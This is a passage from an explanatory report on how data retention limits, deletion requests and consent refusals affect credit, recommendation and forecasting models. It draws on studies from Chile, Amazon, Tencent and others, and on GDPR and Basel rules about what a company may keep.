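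Yahoo said it returned to keeping data for 18 months because it needed to keep up with its competitors. It offered personalised shopping recommendations and news pages as well as search, and its chief trust officer, Anne Toth, said that finding patterns for such personalisation required more data on what users did. Chiou and Tucker could hardly have detected any improvement in personalisation, because they measured repeat searches, which do not show whether a news page suits its reader. They treat this third change only as a check on the other two, because Yahoo made it for its own commercial reasons.

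Yahoo and Bing were also small rivals of Google, which had over 90% of the European market, and the economists suggest that they were experimenting with privacy as a way to win users. A company with many more searches might lose less from a shorter retention period because it collects enough data in a few weeks, or it might lose more because it has built more products on old data. The study can't show which would happen. It also can't show effects after several years, partly because Yahoo abandoned its short retention period.

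The research had no outside funding, but Tucker disclosed support from Google for other work. Google had an interest in the conclusion, since critics argued that its store of past searches kept competitors out of the market. That is not evidence of an error in the estimates, but a replication with a search company's internal data would be more informative than reinterpreting these nine numbers.

### Chile's deletion of default records

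Chile's experience is more relevant to the lender and much better measured. In February 2012 a new law ordered Chilean credit bureaus to stop reporting defaults recorded up to December 2011 for everyone whose defaults totaled less than 2.5 million pesos, about 5,000 US dollars. It covered roughly 2.8 million people, or 21% of adults. According to press reports, the law was meant to help people who were in financial trouble because of the 2010 earthquake. In the bureaus' files, everyone it covered now looked the same as people who had never defaulted. The law applied once, and the bureaus recorded new defaults as before.

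Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2017), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, followed 5.6 million bank borrowers through the change. Banks could still see defaults on other banks' loans, because the banking regulator shares those separately, but they could no longer see other defaults, such as unpaid department-store debts and utility bills, and bounced cheques.

The economists first estimated how much the missing records affected predictions. They did not have the banks' own models, so they built random forests, each of which averaged the predictions of 150 decision trees. The forests predicted whether someone who took out a new loan would fall further behind on bank debt over the next six months. One version used the banks' data and the bureau records, and the other used only the banks' data.

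The loss was small by an overall measure. On borrowers the model had not seen in training, the average log likelihood (the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened, where closer to zero is better) fell from −0.295 to −0.305. This is equivalent to the typical probability of the true outcome falling from 74.5% to 73.7%.

Individual predictions changed much more. For people with a bureau default, the predicted chance of default fell in 95% of cases, by 32% on average. For people without one, it rose in 89% of cases, by 29% on average, because the model could no longer tell them apart from people who had defaulted.

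To measure how this affected lending, Liberman and colleagues divided borrowers into three groups: those whose predicted default fell by at least 15%, those for whom it rose by at least 15%, and those in between. They compared new borrowing in the first two groups with that in the middle group, before and after the law. Predictions for the middle group barely changed, so its borrowing should show what would have happened anyway.

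| | Predicted default fell | Predicted default rose |
|---|---|---|
| People | 608,000 | 2.1 million |
| Average change in predicted default | −29% | +22% |
| New borrowing per person over six months | up 17,000 pesos (11.8%) | down 14,000 pesos (6.4%) |
| Total new borrowing | up about $20 million | down about $60 million |

Almost everyone in the group that gained had a default on record, compared with almost nobody in the group that lost. Together the two groups borrowed 3.5% (about $40 million) less over six months than they would have without the law. The median interest rate on small loans, which mostly go to people without defaults, rose 5.3 percentage points from 26%, while rates on large loans did not change.

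The comparison assumes that the law did not affect the middle group. The economists tested this at the 2.5 million peso threshold, below which default records were deleted. In the middle group, borrowing did not differ between people with defaults just below the threshold and those just above it. Among people whose predicted default had fallen, those just below the threshold borrowed considerably more. Borrowing in the main groups had also moved in parallel during the year before the law.

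Borrowing by people with defaults rose by 46% relative to people without them, but that figure is misleading on its own because part of the gap came from lenders cutting back on loans to people without defaults. Studying only the people whose records were deleted would have missed the larger, opposite effect on everyone else.

Whether the law did harm overall depends on more than the amount of credit. Liberman and colleagues estimate that it raised the losses from adverse selection by 66%. These losses arise when lenders set prices based on average risk, which leads safer people to borrow less. The estimate assumes that lenders charge no more than their costs. With high enough profit margins, the law could do no net harm or even some good. The estimate also leaves out any benefits outside lending, such as people with a clean record finding it easier to get a job.

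The people Congress set out to help got more credit on average, but poorer borrowers without defaults lost credit because they resembled people with defaults. Seth Zimmerman, one of the economists, remarks in Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People's Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable* that often "policies that restrict information hurt the kinds of people you intend to help," which is true here of the second group.

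In a partial parallel, US credit bureaus removed public records other than bankruptcies from consumers' credit reports in 2017. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* estimates that people who lost such a record became 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card a year later, and 0.5 points more likely to have a car loan. Their card limits rose by 6%, and their card debt also rose. Among people who had never had a public record, credit moved away from parts of the market where such records had been common.

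In both cases, lenders lost facts about the people applying to them, so the results concern the history used at prediction time. The invented lender's 24-month limit would have the same kind of effect if it erased a returning customer's earlier default, but not if it only deleted the files of borrowers who never come back. The Chilean law removed recent defaults along with old ones, so the results do not show how quickly a default record loses its value. The missing records were also a small part of what banks knew. For the average person covered by the law, about 85% of the amount in default was bank debt that banks could still see. A lender with fewer other sources would probably lose more.

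### Sales histories at Amazon

Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, used Amazon's retail sales data to ask whether more data make forecasts more accurate. Bajari was Amazon's chief economist at the time. The study separates two ways in which a retailer's data can grow: the number of products, N, and the number of periods for which a product has been on sale, T. In theory the relative forecast error shrinks in proportion to:

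1/√N + 1/√T

Both terms have diminishing returns. Ignoring constants, the time term is 0.29 for a product with 12 months of sales, 0.20 with 24 months, and 0.13 with 60 months. The second year therefore removes 29% of this part of the error, and the next three years together remove 37% of what is left.

In Amazon's data, forecasts improved as products built up a longer history, but adding more products made almost no difference. The formula may explain why, since a retailer with 10,000 products has a product term of only 0.01, and doubling the number of products would reduce the total error very little. Similarly, a lender that expanded into new kinds of loans might not improve its predictions for the old kinds.

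The Amazon study is the clearest evidence from a large company that longer histories help, but Amazon did not delete anything in it. The economists measured how accuracy changes as a product's history gets longer, and the gain includes the early months, when each new observation helps most. A retention limit would instead remove the oldest sales of well-established products. If the theoretical rate holds, those months have the smallest effect on accuracy, and if demand drifts they may have none.

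Forecasts like these also need much less personal data than credit scores do. To predict next month's sales of a kettle, Amazon needs to know how many it sold in earlier months, and it can keep those totals without knowing who bought the kettles.

### How much of a user's history a recommender needs

Recommender systems, which suggest films, songs or products, make it easier to separate training records from the history used at prediction time. A company trains the model on many people's choices, then gives it one user's past choices to produce a ranked list of suggestions. Researchers can shorten that user's history without changing the trained model.

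Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025), in *What Data is Really Necessary?*, searched for the smallest part of each user's history that kept a set share of the original recommendation quality. They used public data on film ratings from Netflix and MovieLens and on music listening from the Million Song Dataset. They tested two models that recommend items related to the ones a user has already chosen. EASE learns how strongly each item predicts every other, and ItemKNN, a simpler method, looks for items that the same people tend to choose.

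If a 2% loss of quality was acceptable, the smallest histories found with EASE contained 49% of the original choices for Netflix, 61% for MovieLens and 67% for the Million Song Dataset. With ItemKNN, the figures were 27%, 16% and 49%. If no loss was acceptable, EASE allowed almost no data to be removed, and ItemKNN allowed at most about 12%.

The difference between the two results comes partly from how the researchers measured quality. They compared the ranking from each shortened history with the same model's ranking from the full history, so "no loss" required a nearly identical list. Tests on held-back choices showed less harm from shortening the histories. One simple method, which kept each user's least popular choices first, made ItemKNN's predictions about 1% better than the full history did.

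People with long histories could lose a larger share of them than people with short ones, probably because their choices repeat the same information. Users with histories of the same length also differed widely, so a regulator would find it hard to defend a single figure for how much data a recommender "needs". The savings also came from keeping the most useful records, whatever their age, which a rule that deletes everything older than a certain date would not do. Finding those records required reading the whole history first, and for EASE on Netflix the best method ran the model more than 6,000 times per user.

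Gusak, Sukhorukov and Frolov (2025), in *Recommendation Is a Dish Better Served Warm*, used a cruder way to cut data, which needs no search. They gave trained models a random sample of each user's past choices and gradually increased its size. Across four datasets and four models, recommendation quality levelled off after roughly 4 to 12 choices. A model that takes the order of choices into account needed more than the others, up to 12 on a dataset of beauty products. The sample came from each user's whole history, so the study did not test whether recent choices are more useful than old ones.

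They also retrained the models with fewer interactions for one item at a time, repeating this for 1,000 items. An item needed about 6 to 15 interactions before the models began to recommend it much more often. If a shop sells a specialist book once every three months, 60 months of records contain 20 sales and 24 months contain 8, which would be too few on some of these datasets. A shorter training window could therefore push niche items out of the recommendations while hardly affecting bestsellers.

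By contrast, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Chinese technology company Tencent, report in *ChronicleRec* that extending a user's history from tens of actions to thousands consistently improves predictions of clicks and purchases. Their system compresses the history into a short series of summaries, keeping recent actions in full detail and averaging older ones over longer stretches. It outperformed versions that used only recent actions and came close to a model that processed the full history with much more computation. It also produced significant gains in a seven-day test on live advertising.

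The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Gusak and colleagues found the point after which more choices brought only small improvements, but an advertising platform that serves billions of requests can profit from small improvements. Tencent sells advertising space, which gives its engineers a reason to value long histories, though they did compare long histories with shorter ones.

A history of thousands of actions may cover only a short, recent period. One of the two datasets in the Tencent study, KuaiRand, records a month of activity on a short-video app, with almost 12,000 actions for the average user. The engineers used at most the latest 2,048, about five days of activity for the average user. A rule that deleted viewing records after 24 months would not have removed any of them. The evidence that thousands of actions help is therefore strong for heavy users of an app, but there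 is little evidence here on whether actions from three years ago help.

### Hard limits and fading weights

Fei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Link Prediction Through Structural Proximity*, tested the effect of data's age more directly. In temporal link prediction, a system uses a record of past connections, such as who edited which page or who followed whom, to predict the next one. The researchers used Personalized PageRank, which predicts the items a walker would reach most often by starting at one user, following past connections at random, and regularly returning to the start. The method needs no training, so its predictions depend entirely on the history it is given at prediction time.

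The researchers compared three ways of treating old connections: giving every connection the same weight, using only those from a recent window of time, or letting each connection's weight fade with age. Under the last method, a connection of age a has weight 2^(−a/h), which halves with each half-life h. For each dataset, they picked the window or half-life that worked best on validation data.

The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, multiplied by 100, on eight datasets. A prediction scores 1 if the system ranks the true next connection first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on.

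| Dataset | Full history, equal weights | Best recent window | Fading weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (page edits) | 85.4 | 86.7 | 90.7 |
| Reddit (activity in forums) | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.5 |
| LastFM (songs played) | 31.5 | 40.7 | 43.1 |
| UCI (messages) | 51.4 | 66.3 | 72.6 |
| Flights | 85.1 | 85.2 | 85.7 |
| YouTube (follows) | 72.1 | 71.2 | 75.6 |
| Flickr (follows) | 70.5 | 70.8 | 73.8 |
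| Cryptocurrency transactions | 71.1 | 75.3 | 78.7 |

On Reddit, the best window covered the entire history, and on YouTube, the full history beat the best window. On the other six datasets, a shorter window did better than the full history, by 15 points for messages and 0.1 for flights. Two services with similar products could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about how long to keep data.

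Fading weights gave the highest score on all eight datasets. Old connections still held useful information, even where treating them as equal to new ones made predictions much worse. In the final tests on the wider set of 14 datasets, fading weights matched or beat the window on every dataset. The largest difference was on a dataset of product reviews, where fading weights scored 37.0 and the window scored 28.2.

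These time spans are short compared with most retention periods. The Wikipedia and Reddit records, for example, each cover about one month. The datasets show that the best window varies, but a company can't use them to decide whether to keep its own records for two years or five. The researchers also chose each window to suit the data, and a company that must follow a legal limit may end up with a worse one.

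A deletion deadline alone gives a record full weight until the deadline and none afterward. The lender could also give older loans less weight, which would change how much the deadline affects the model. Suppose it gave its newest labelled loans full weight and halved that weight with every further 12 months of age. Shortening retention from 60 months to 24 would still delete 75% of its labelled loans, but those loans would carry only 47% of the total weight in the model.

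## What if the deleted records are not a random sample?

The earlier estimates of chance error assume that the loan records the lender keeps resemble those it deletes. Deletion rules often break this assumption because they remove records of defaults, records of people who leave or object, or whole years of records. Collecting more records can make up for random deletion, but it doesn't help when the same kinds of records keep disappearing.

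### When defaults disappear more often

The lender with 24-month retention has 120,000 labelled loans, of which 3,600 defaulted and 116,400 were repaid. If further deletions remove 10% of the repaid loans and 20% of the defaults, 104,760 repaid loans and 2,880 defaults remain. The measured default rate is then 2,880/107,640, or 2.68%, although the true rate is still 3%.

More generally, if the lender loses a share d of its repaid loans and twice that share of its defaults, it measures a rate of:

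0.03(1 − 2d) / (0.03(1 − 2d) + 0.97(1 − d))

The last column of the table shows how many defaults the lender would fail to expect among the next 120,000 loans.

| Repaid loans deleted | Defaults deleted | Measured default rate | Defaults not expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2.97% | 35 |
| 5% | 10% | 2.85% | 184 |
| 10% | 20% | 2.68% | 389 |
| 20% | 40% | 2.27% | 880 |

This lender's typical error from chance alone is about 59 defaults a year. The bias in the first row is smaller than this error, and the bias in the second row is about three times as large.

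The lender can correct this bias if it knows the deletion rates. Selective deletion multiplies the odds of default (defaults divided by repaid loans) by (1 − 2d)/(1 − d), which is 0.89 when d is 10%. If deletion depends only on whether the borrower defaulted, this factor is the same for every kind of borrower. In a logistic regression, the weights stay correct apart from random error, and only the constant b changes, falling by 0.12. The model still ranks applicants correctly but understates everyone's risk. A lender that rejects applicants above a predicted risk of 5% would accept people whose actual risk is as high as 5.6%. Adding 0.12 back to the constant corrects the predictions.

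The bias is harder to notice when a rule erases the default but leaves the borrower on file, as Chile's law did. If the lender lost the default entry on 20% of its defaulted loans, it would still have 120,000 rows, but 720 of them would wrongly show a repaid loan. Its measured default rate would be 2.4% instead of 3%, and it could not detect the error by checking for missing rows.

The German rules on credit agencies skew the sample in another way. The three-year period for a default starts at payment, so an unpaid debt stays on file longer than a settled one. A score trained on the oldest entries would therefore be based mostly on people who never paid.

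### Customers who left

Some rules, such as India's three-year limit for large platforms, require companies to delete a person's data after a period of inactivity. This affects companies that predict which customers will leave, because the deleted records are those of customers who left.

Suppose 1,000 people join a platform and 20% of the remaining customers leave each year. After six years, 262 are still active. The platform still has the files of the 250 who left in the last three years, but it has deleted those of the 488 who left earlier. None of the 512 customers left in its records quit in their first three years, so a churn model trained on those records would predict that customers never leave that early.

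The platform can avoid this error by learning about early departures only from people who joined in the last three years, since none of them can have been inactive long enough for their records to be deleted. But then it can't compare them with customers who joined earlier.

A shorter limit can remove every example of the outcome a model is meant to predict. *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (Mismar, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) describes a churn model for a mobile operator with tens of millions of prepaid customers. Prepaid customers have no contract to cancel, so the operator counts them as lost after 180 days without a top-up. The model uses six months of history to predict departures three months ahead. If the operator deleted accounts after 180 days of inactivity, it would lose each departed customer's history on the day it learned the outcome. With an 18-month limit,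 it would have a year after that day to use the data. Departed customers are usually a small minority, so a model has few examples of them even before any deletion.

An inactivity rule would probably raise the lender's measured default rate, because a borrower who repays may never contact the lender again, while the lender keeps writing to a borrower who owes it money. If the rule removed 10% of the repaid loans and no defaults, the measured rate would rise from 3% to 3.32%.

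### Who asks for deletion

Borrowers' own requests could push the rate in the same direction, because the lender can refuse to erase a file it needs in order to claim an unpaid debt. The effect depends on who asks for erasure, and there is little evidence about that. EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) calls erasure one of the most frequently exercised data protection rights. It draws on a questionnaire answered by 764 organisations, but the regulators did not question the people who had made requests.

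Dam, Henzl and Klausner (2023), in *Delete My Account*, found no research on how use of the right to have data deleted varies with age, income or other characteristics. They suggested that women and members of marginalised groups might use it more, to protect themselves from harassment, or that wealthier people might, because they know their rights better. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023), a study of how deletion affects fairness, considered both the case where most requests came from privileged groups and the case where most came from unprivileged ones.

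The evidence on age is better. Two Cisco surveys found that younger people were much more likely than older people to make requests about their data. In the *2023 Consumer Privacy Survey*, 32% of respondents aged 18 to 24 said they had asked a company to change or delete their data, compared with 4% in the oldest group and 19% overall. The next year's survey found that 46% of people aged 25 to 34 had used their rights to access, correct, delete or transfer data, compared with 16% of those aged 65 and over. Cisco sells security products, and its figures are self-reported. They also cover all the companies people deal with and combine deletions with other requests, so a single lender would probably receive far fewer deletion requests than they suggest.

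As an extreme case, suppose 20,000 of the lender's 120,000 labelled loans went to borrowers under 25, who default at 6%, and the other 100,000 went to older borrowers, who default at 2.4%, for an overall rate of 3%. If 32% of the younger borrowers and 4% of the older ones had their records deleted, the measured rate would fall to 2.85%. But the rates within the two groups would still be 6% and 2.4%, so a model that takes age into account would not be biased. It would be biased if young borrowers who defaulted were more likely to ask for deletion than young borrowers who repaid.

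Experiments on public datasets also suggest that the effect depends on how closely the reason for deletion is related to the outcome being predicted. Dam and colleagues simulated deletion requests in four datasets of 830 to 30,162 records, with some records at least twice as likely to be deleted as others. In the largest dataset, the models predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Deleting mainly younger people had little effect there, while deleting mainly married people did more harm, and marital status is a strong predictor of income in these data. When records with one outcome were more likely to be deleted, models in the two larger datasets usually did worse than after random deletion, but on average the difference was mostly negligible until about 20% of the records had been deleted.

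People could reduce a model's accuracy much more by coordinating their deletion requests. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures and deleted 9,000 of them (36%) in batches of 1,000, retraining after each batch. They ranked the pictures by Shapley value, which measures how much each one adds to accuracy on average across many possible training sets. Accuracy was 83.2% after random deletion, 81.6% after they deleted the most valuable pictures in an order fixed at the start, and 62.7% when they recalculated the values after each update.

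The last figure shows what an opponent could do with full knowledge of the training data, which ordinary borrowers don't have. When Cianfarani and Cohen chose deletions by estimating each picture's value without using the rest of the training set, the deletions did less damage than random ones, though the researchers think noise in their estimates may explain that. A union of borrowers or a writers' guild could come closer to the damage of a fully informed opponent if its members shared information. The result also comes from one set of pictures and one type of model.

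### Opt-outs at a travel intermediary

Refusing consent prevents a company from collecting data, and refusals are more common than deletion requests. In 2025, most internet users in the EU refused to let companies use their personal data for advertising, and 56.2% restricted or refused access to their location, according to Eurostat figures reported by Euronews (2026). A model trained on location data might therefore learn from a minority of users.

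The best measurement of how refusals change a company's data comes from *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023), which uses data from a company that works for many travel sites. The company tracks visitors with cookies, small files that let it recognise a browser, and predicts whether each visitor will buy from the site they are on. If a purchase seems unlikely, it shows advertisements from rival sites. Once the GDPR applied, visitors who refused consent disappeared from its data.

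The economists compared sites in five large European countries with sites in the United States, Canada and Russia, using data from April to July 2018. The table shows the GDPR's estimated effect.

| What the intermediary recorded | Change |
|---|---|
| Cookies | down 12.5% |
| Searches | down 10.7% |
| Cookies that reappeared four weeks later | up 0.5 percentage points from 6.0%, or about 8% |
| Share of searches by people who went on to buy | up 0.9 points |
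| Average predicted chance of buying | no detectable change |
| Mean squared error of the predictions | up 0.013 |
| AUC | no detectable change |

The remaining visitors were easier to follow, and Aridor and colleagues give two explanations. People may refuse consent on sites they rarely use, which leaves the regular customers. Others may previously have protected themselves by deleting cookies or using blockers, which made each search appear to come from a new visitor. When they refused consent instead, these false visitors disappeared from the data. Aridor and colleagues found some evidence for both and more for the second. Advertisers also raised their bids by about 12%, probably because they could more often link a purchase to an advertisement.

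The prediction results show that selective loss can reduce one kind of accuracy without reducing another. AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random buyer above a random non-buyer, did not get worse. But the share of buyers rose while the average prediction hardly moved, so the predicted probabilities became too low. The economists attribute the larger squared error mainly to the model's slow adjustment to this change in the mix of visitors. That may explain only part of the increase. A squared error can't exceed 1, so by a rough calculation, 0.9 percentage points more buyers could add at most 0.009 to the average, while the measured increase was 0.013. The estimates are imprecise enough that the difference could be due to chance.

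The intermediary also had an easier prediction task than the lender. People who refused consent left its training data, but they also left the group whose purchases it had to predict. The lender must still assess new applicants who resemble the borrowers whose records it deleted, such as young people who apply after young borrowers have had their files deleted.

### A history without a recession

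An age limit applies equally to every borrower, but it removes whole periods from the data. Suppose the lender's 3% default rate is a long-run average of 2.5% in four ordinary years and 5% in one recession year out of every five. With 12 labelled months, the lender would measure 2.5% most of the time and expect 3,000 defaults a year. In a recession it would have 6,000. A year later, once the recession loans were labelled, it would measure 5% and might refuse good borrowers just as conditions improved. With 48 labelled months, it would measure 3.1% in most years and 2.5% once the recession records had been deleted. A recession may also change who defaults, for example by hitting builders harder than nurses, and correcting the average would not account for that.

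Banking rules address this problem directly. The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors based at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), sets international standards that countries then write into their own laws. The standard that BIS (2022) publishes for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need requires at least the following history:

| What the bank estimates | Minimum history |
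|---|---|
| Probability of default | 5 years |
| Share of a retail loan lost after default | 5 years |
| Share of a corporate or government loan lost after default | 7 years, ideally a full economic cycle |

The data used to estimate the probability of default should include a representative mix of good and bad years, and a bank with a longer relevant history must use it. The estimate for a retail loan should be based on the historical average of one-year default rates. If these rules applied to the lender, the label delay would leave it with only one complete yearly rate under 24-month retention and four under 60-month retention. It would need to keep loan files for 72 months to have five.

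Yearly totals could meet part of this requirement, but the standard also requires banks to store enough detail to sort past borrowers into new risk grades if the rating system changes, which totals would not allow. Where national law contains these duties, a bank has a much better reason under the GDPR to keep old loan files than an ordinary lender. The standard also requires the estimates to play an essential role in approving credit, so a bank could argue that capital calculation and credit scoring belong together.

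### Repairing the sample

**Reweighting** gives more weight to the kinds of records that deletion has thinned out. If 68% of younger borrowers' records survive, each one counts as 1/0.68, or 1.47 loans, and if 96% of older borrowers' records survive, each one counts as 1/0.96, or 1.04. In the example above, this brings the measured rate back to 3%. The lender has to know the survival rates, so it should count deletions in each group as they happen, with separate counts for defaults and repaid loans. The estimate is still noisier than before the deletions because it rests on fewer examples. Reweighting also can't help if every record of some kind is gone, such as when the lender has last year's loans but none from a recession.

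**Stress scenarios** are used to estimate what would happen in conditions missing from the data. Banks under the Basel standard must test their capital requirements against at least a mild recession, such as two consecutive quarters of zero growth. To estimate how many borrowers would default, a bank needs to know how its borrowers reacted to earlier downturns. BIS suggests estimating the effects of large deteriorations from small ones in the bank's own data and from changes in external credit ratings. Small deteriorations may be a poor guide if many borrowers can survive a short loss of income but not a long one.

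A bank can also raise its estimates to allow for what it doesn't know. Under the standard, this is called a margin of conservatism, and it must be larger where the data are worse. The invented lender could raise its 2.5% estimate by half a point to match the long-run average. It would still need some evidence for the size of the margin, and safe borrowers would pay more if the margin were too large.

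**Pooled or public data** can supply the missing years. The Basel standard accepts outside data for estimates on retail loans if the bank shows a strong link between the outside borrowers and its own, though its own data must remain the main source. Pooling adds no earlier years if every lender has the same retention limit. Ten lenders that each delete files after 24 months would together have 1.2 million labelled loans, all from the same 12 months. The pool would help with small groups such as the self-employed, but it would not cover the missing recession. For that, the lender would need data from a source with a longer history, or published default and unemployment rates, which contain no personal data but do not show which borrowers defaulted.

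### Whether an old recession is still a guide

One argument against long retention is that the old bad years no longer resemble the present. A lender may have tightened its rules since then, and a recession leads to fewer defaults when the state pays people's wages. The Basel standard partly reflects this argument. It requires a bank to show that the economic conditions behind its data are relevant to current and foreseeable ones, and to take account of changes in lending practice. A bank therefore can't justify keeping a file just because it comes from a bad year.

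Records from an old recession may help a lender predict the next one even if the two differ. Suppose the default rate was 2.5% in ordinary years and 5% in the old recession, and the next recession turns out milder, at 4%. A lender that expected the old recession's rate would be 1 percentage point too high, while a lender that had data only from ordinary years would be 1.5 points too low. The old recession is the better guide if the next one has a default rate above 3.75%, halfway between 2.5% and 5%. That threshold would be lower if unexpected defaults cost the lender more than loans it wrongly refused.

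This argument supports keeping a record of how defaults changed in the old recession, and perhaps of which kinds of borrowers they affected most. It is a weaker reason to keep every borrower's file. The lender also needs some of that evidence to judge the critic's claim, since it can't compare a new downturn with an old one if it has deleted all the data from the old one.

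## What may a company keep after the records are gone?

The lender can delete the loan files from an old recession and still keep much of what can be learned from them, if it extracts this before the deletion deadline. For each possible substitute for the files, it has to ask how much of their value the substitute preserves and whether the substitute is itself personal data, in which case the storage limit applies to it too.

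| What the lender keeps | Is it still personal data? | What it saves |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly totals | Usually not, if no total describes only a few people | Default rates and some simple models, in full |
| Anonymised records | No, but credit files are hard to anonymise | Models with a few coarse inputs |
| Embeddings and derived features for each person | Yes | A great deal, but only until the deletion date |
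| Synthetic records | Yes, if they reveal details of real people | Only the patterns the generator learned |
| The trained model | Yes, if someone could get training data out of it | What it learned about the outcome it predicts |

### Totals

To track its default rate, the lender needs only two numbers a month: how many loans it made and how many of them defaulted. A linear regression needs more numbers, but still no individual records. As before, w is the list of weights and x the list of facts about one borrower, now with a 1 added for the constant. Let y be 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. The total squared error that least squares minimises is Σ(y − w·x)², and multiplying out the square gives:

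Σy² − 2w·b + w·Aw, where b = Σxy and A = Σxxᵀ

The vector b holds the sum, over all borrowers, of each input times the outcome. The matrix A holds the sum, over all borrowers, of the product of each pair of inputs. Since Σy² does not depend on the weights, the best weights solve Aw = b. The individual files affect these weights only through A and b.

Suppose the model's only input is whether a borrower has missed a payment before. In one month, 2,000 of 10,000 borrowers had missed one, and 140 of them defaulted, as did 160 of the other 8,000. The lender keeps four numbers: 10,000 loans, 2,000 with a missed payment, 300 defaults, and 140 defaults among people with a missed payment. The weight is (10,000 × 140 − 2,000 × 300) / (10,000 × 2,000 − 2,000²) = 0.05. A missed payment raises the predicted risk by 5 points, from 2% to 7%, and the lender can calculate this after deleting the borrowers'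 files.

With 20 inputs, A has 231 different entries and b has 21. For 48 labelled months, the lender would store 12,096 numbers instead of the roughly 10 million in the files. It can add the totals of different months to fit the model on any range of those months, and it can multiply older months' totals by a smaller number to give them less weight. A 24-month limit on keeping loan files would therefore not reduce this model's accuracy.

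However, the totals contain only what the lender thought to add up. To test later whether debt matters more for the self-employed, it would need a sum it may not have stored. A linear regression can also predict a risk below zero for a very safe borrower, so lenders usually prefer logistic regression.

Logistic regression is harder to reduce to totals. Its fitting formula contains the term log(1 + e^(w·x)) for every borrower, which depends on all of that borrower's inputs and changes whenever the weights change. If all the inputs come in bands, the lender can instead count the loans and defaults for each combination of bands. Five inputs with four bands each give 1,024 combinations, so a year's 120,000 loans would average 117 per combination. Twenty such inputs give about 1.1 trillion combinations, so most borrowers would probably be the only one in their combination, and the counts would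 amount to a copy of the files.

Even a short list of totals can expose one person's data. Suppose only one borrower in a month took out a boat loan. Everyone else contributes zero to the boat-loan row of A, so that row contains this borrower's income, debts and every other input, and the matching entry of b shows whether the person defaulted. The lender should merge such rare categories before it stores the totals. It should also restrict access to successive versions of them. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who sees an exact sum before and after one person's removal can find that person's value by subtraction.

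### Anonymised records

The table of 1,024 combinations is also probably the most detailed version of the loan files that the lender could anonymise. EU guidance from 2014, which regulators were still applying a decade later, treats data as anonymous if nobody can single out a person, link that person's records or infer information about them. Data that fail one of these tests need a thorough evaluation of the risk of identification. The lender would have to merge combinations that contain only a few loans.

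The lender could then keep the table indefinitely, including the recession data, and fit a scorecard with five coarse inputs. It would lose the other 15 inputs and the differences between borrowers within a band. To find out how much these improve the model, the lender can fit the small and the full model on its current files and compare them before it has to delete the old files.

### Embeddings and derived features

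An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a photo, a text or a customer's history, so that similar items get similar numbers. A company that deletes the original and keeps the list may still hold personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains that information can relate to a person even in an encoded form that only a machine can read. If the lender turned each borrower's payment history into 64 numbers, almost every list would be unique, and each would usually still be linked to an account.

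When a lender deletes a borrower's file, it must delete simpler derived features too, such as the borrower's ratio of debt to income, even though they take less space than the file and may reveal less in a breach. Embeddings also become less useful when the company replaces the model that made them, because the new model's numbers have different meanings and the company no longer has the original records to convert.

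### Synthetic data

Synthetic data are invented records that imitate real ones. To make them, a company usually trains a generator, a model that produces new records, on the real data and then deletes the originals. The synthetic records can be useful only to the extent that the generator learned something from the real ones.

For example, the lender could invent 480,000 borrowers whose totals match A and b. A linear regression on these borrowers would give the right weights, but the lender could have calculated those from the totals alone. If high debt were especially risky for the self-employed, the invented records would not show this unless the lender had included it in the totals. Ten million invented records based on 3,600 real defaults would still contain the evidence of only 3,600 defaults, although a program that treated them as real would report far more confidence.

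A more flexible generator can learn more of these patterns, but it can also memorise real borrowers and reproduce them. CNIL's advice on when to attack a model to check for leaks lists several warning signs: rare or duplicated training records, many parameters relative to the amount of data, and a model whose purpose is to produce data like its training data. The last always applies to a generator of synthetic loan files. The lender therefore has to test the generator for leaks, as it would any other trained model, and also test the records it produced.

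### When a trained model is personal data

Most companies would rather keep the trained model than any of these substitutes. In September 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data is itself personal data. In December, the EDPB answered that such models cannot always be considered anonymous and that regulators must decide case by case. Information from the training set may remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to repeat it.

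For a model to count as anonymous, two risks must be insignificant for every person in the training data:

- that someone could extract personal data about them directly from the model, including by statistical inference
- that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to

An assessment of whether a model is anonymous must cover all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people from it, given the cost, time and technology available. A public model needs to withstand more kinds of attack than one that only a few employees can access. A model designed to provide personal data from its training set, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, is never anonymous.

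A company that claims its model is anonymous has to provide the evidence. Regulators can look at how it chose and reduced its training data, whether it used techniques that limit memorisation, and how the model performed against known attacks. In one such attack, membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training set. The EDPB warns that passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks it covered. If a company cannot document its claim, the regulator may find the company in breach of its duty to demonstrate compliance.

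CNIL reads the opinion as meaning that the GDPR applies to models trained on personal data "in most cases", which is stronger than the EDPB's wording. The difference may matter little for large language models, because people have repeatedly extracted training text from them. But it matters a great deal for the lender, whose loan-default model has 21 weights estimated from 120,000 loans and therefore little room to store anyone's file.

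Even so, the lender would have to check for rare inputs. If only one borrower had a boat loan, the fitting software would push the boat-loan weight as low as it could if that borrower repaid, and as high as it could if they defaulted. Anyone who saw the weights and knew who had the boat loan would learn whether that borrower had repaid. Merging rare categories solves this. So does regularisation, which the EDPB mentions; ridge regression is one form of it.

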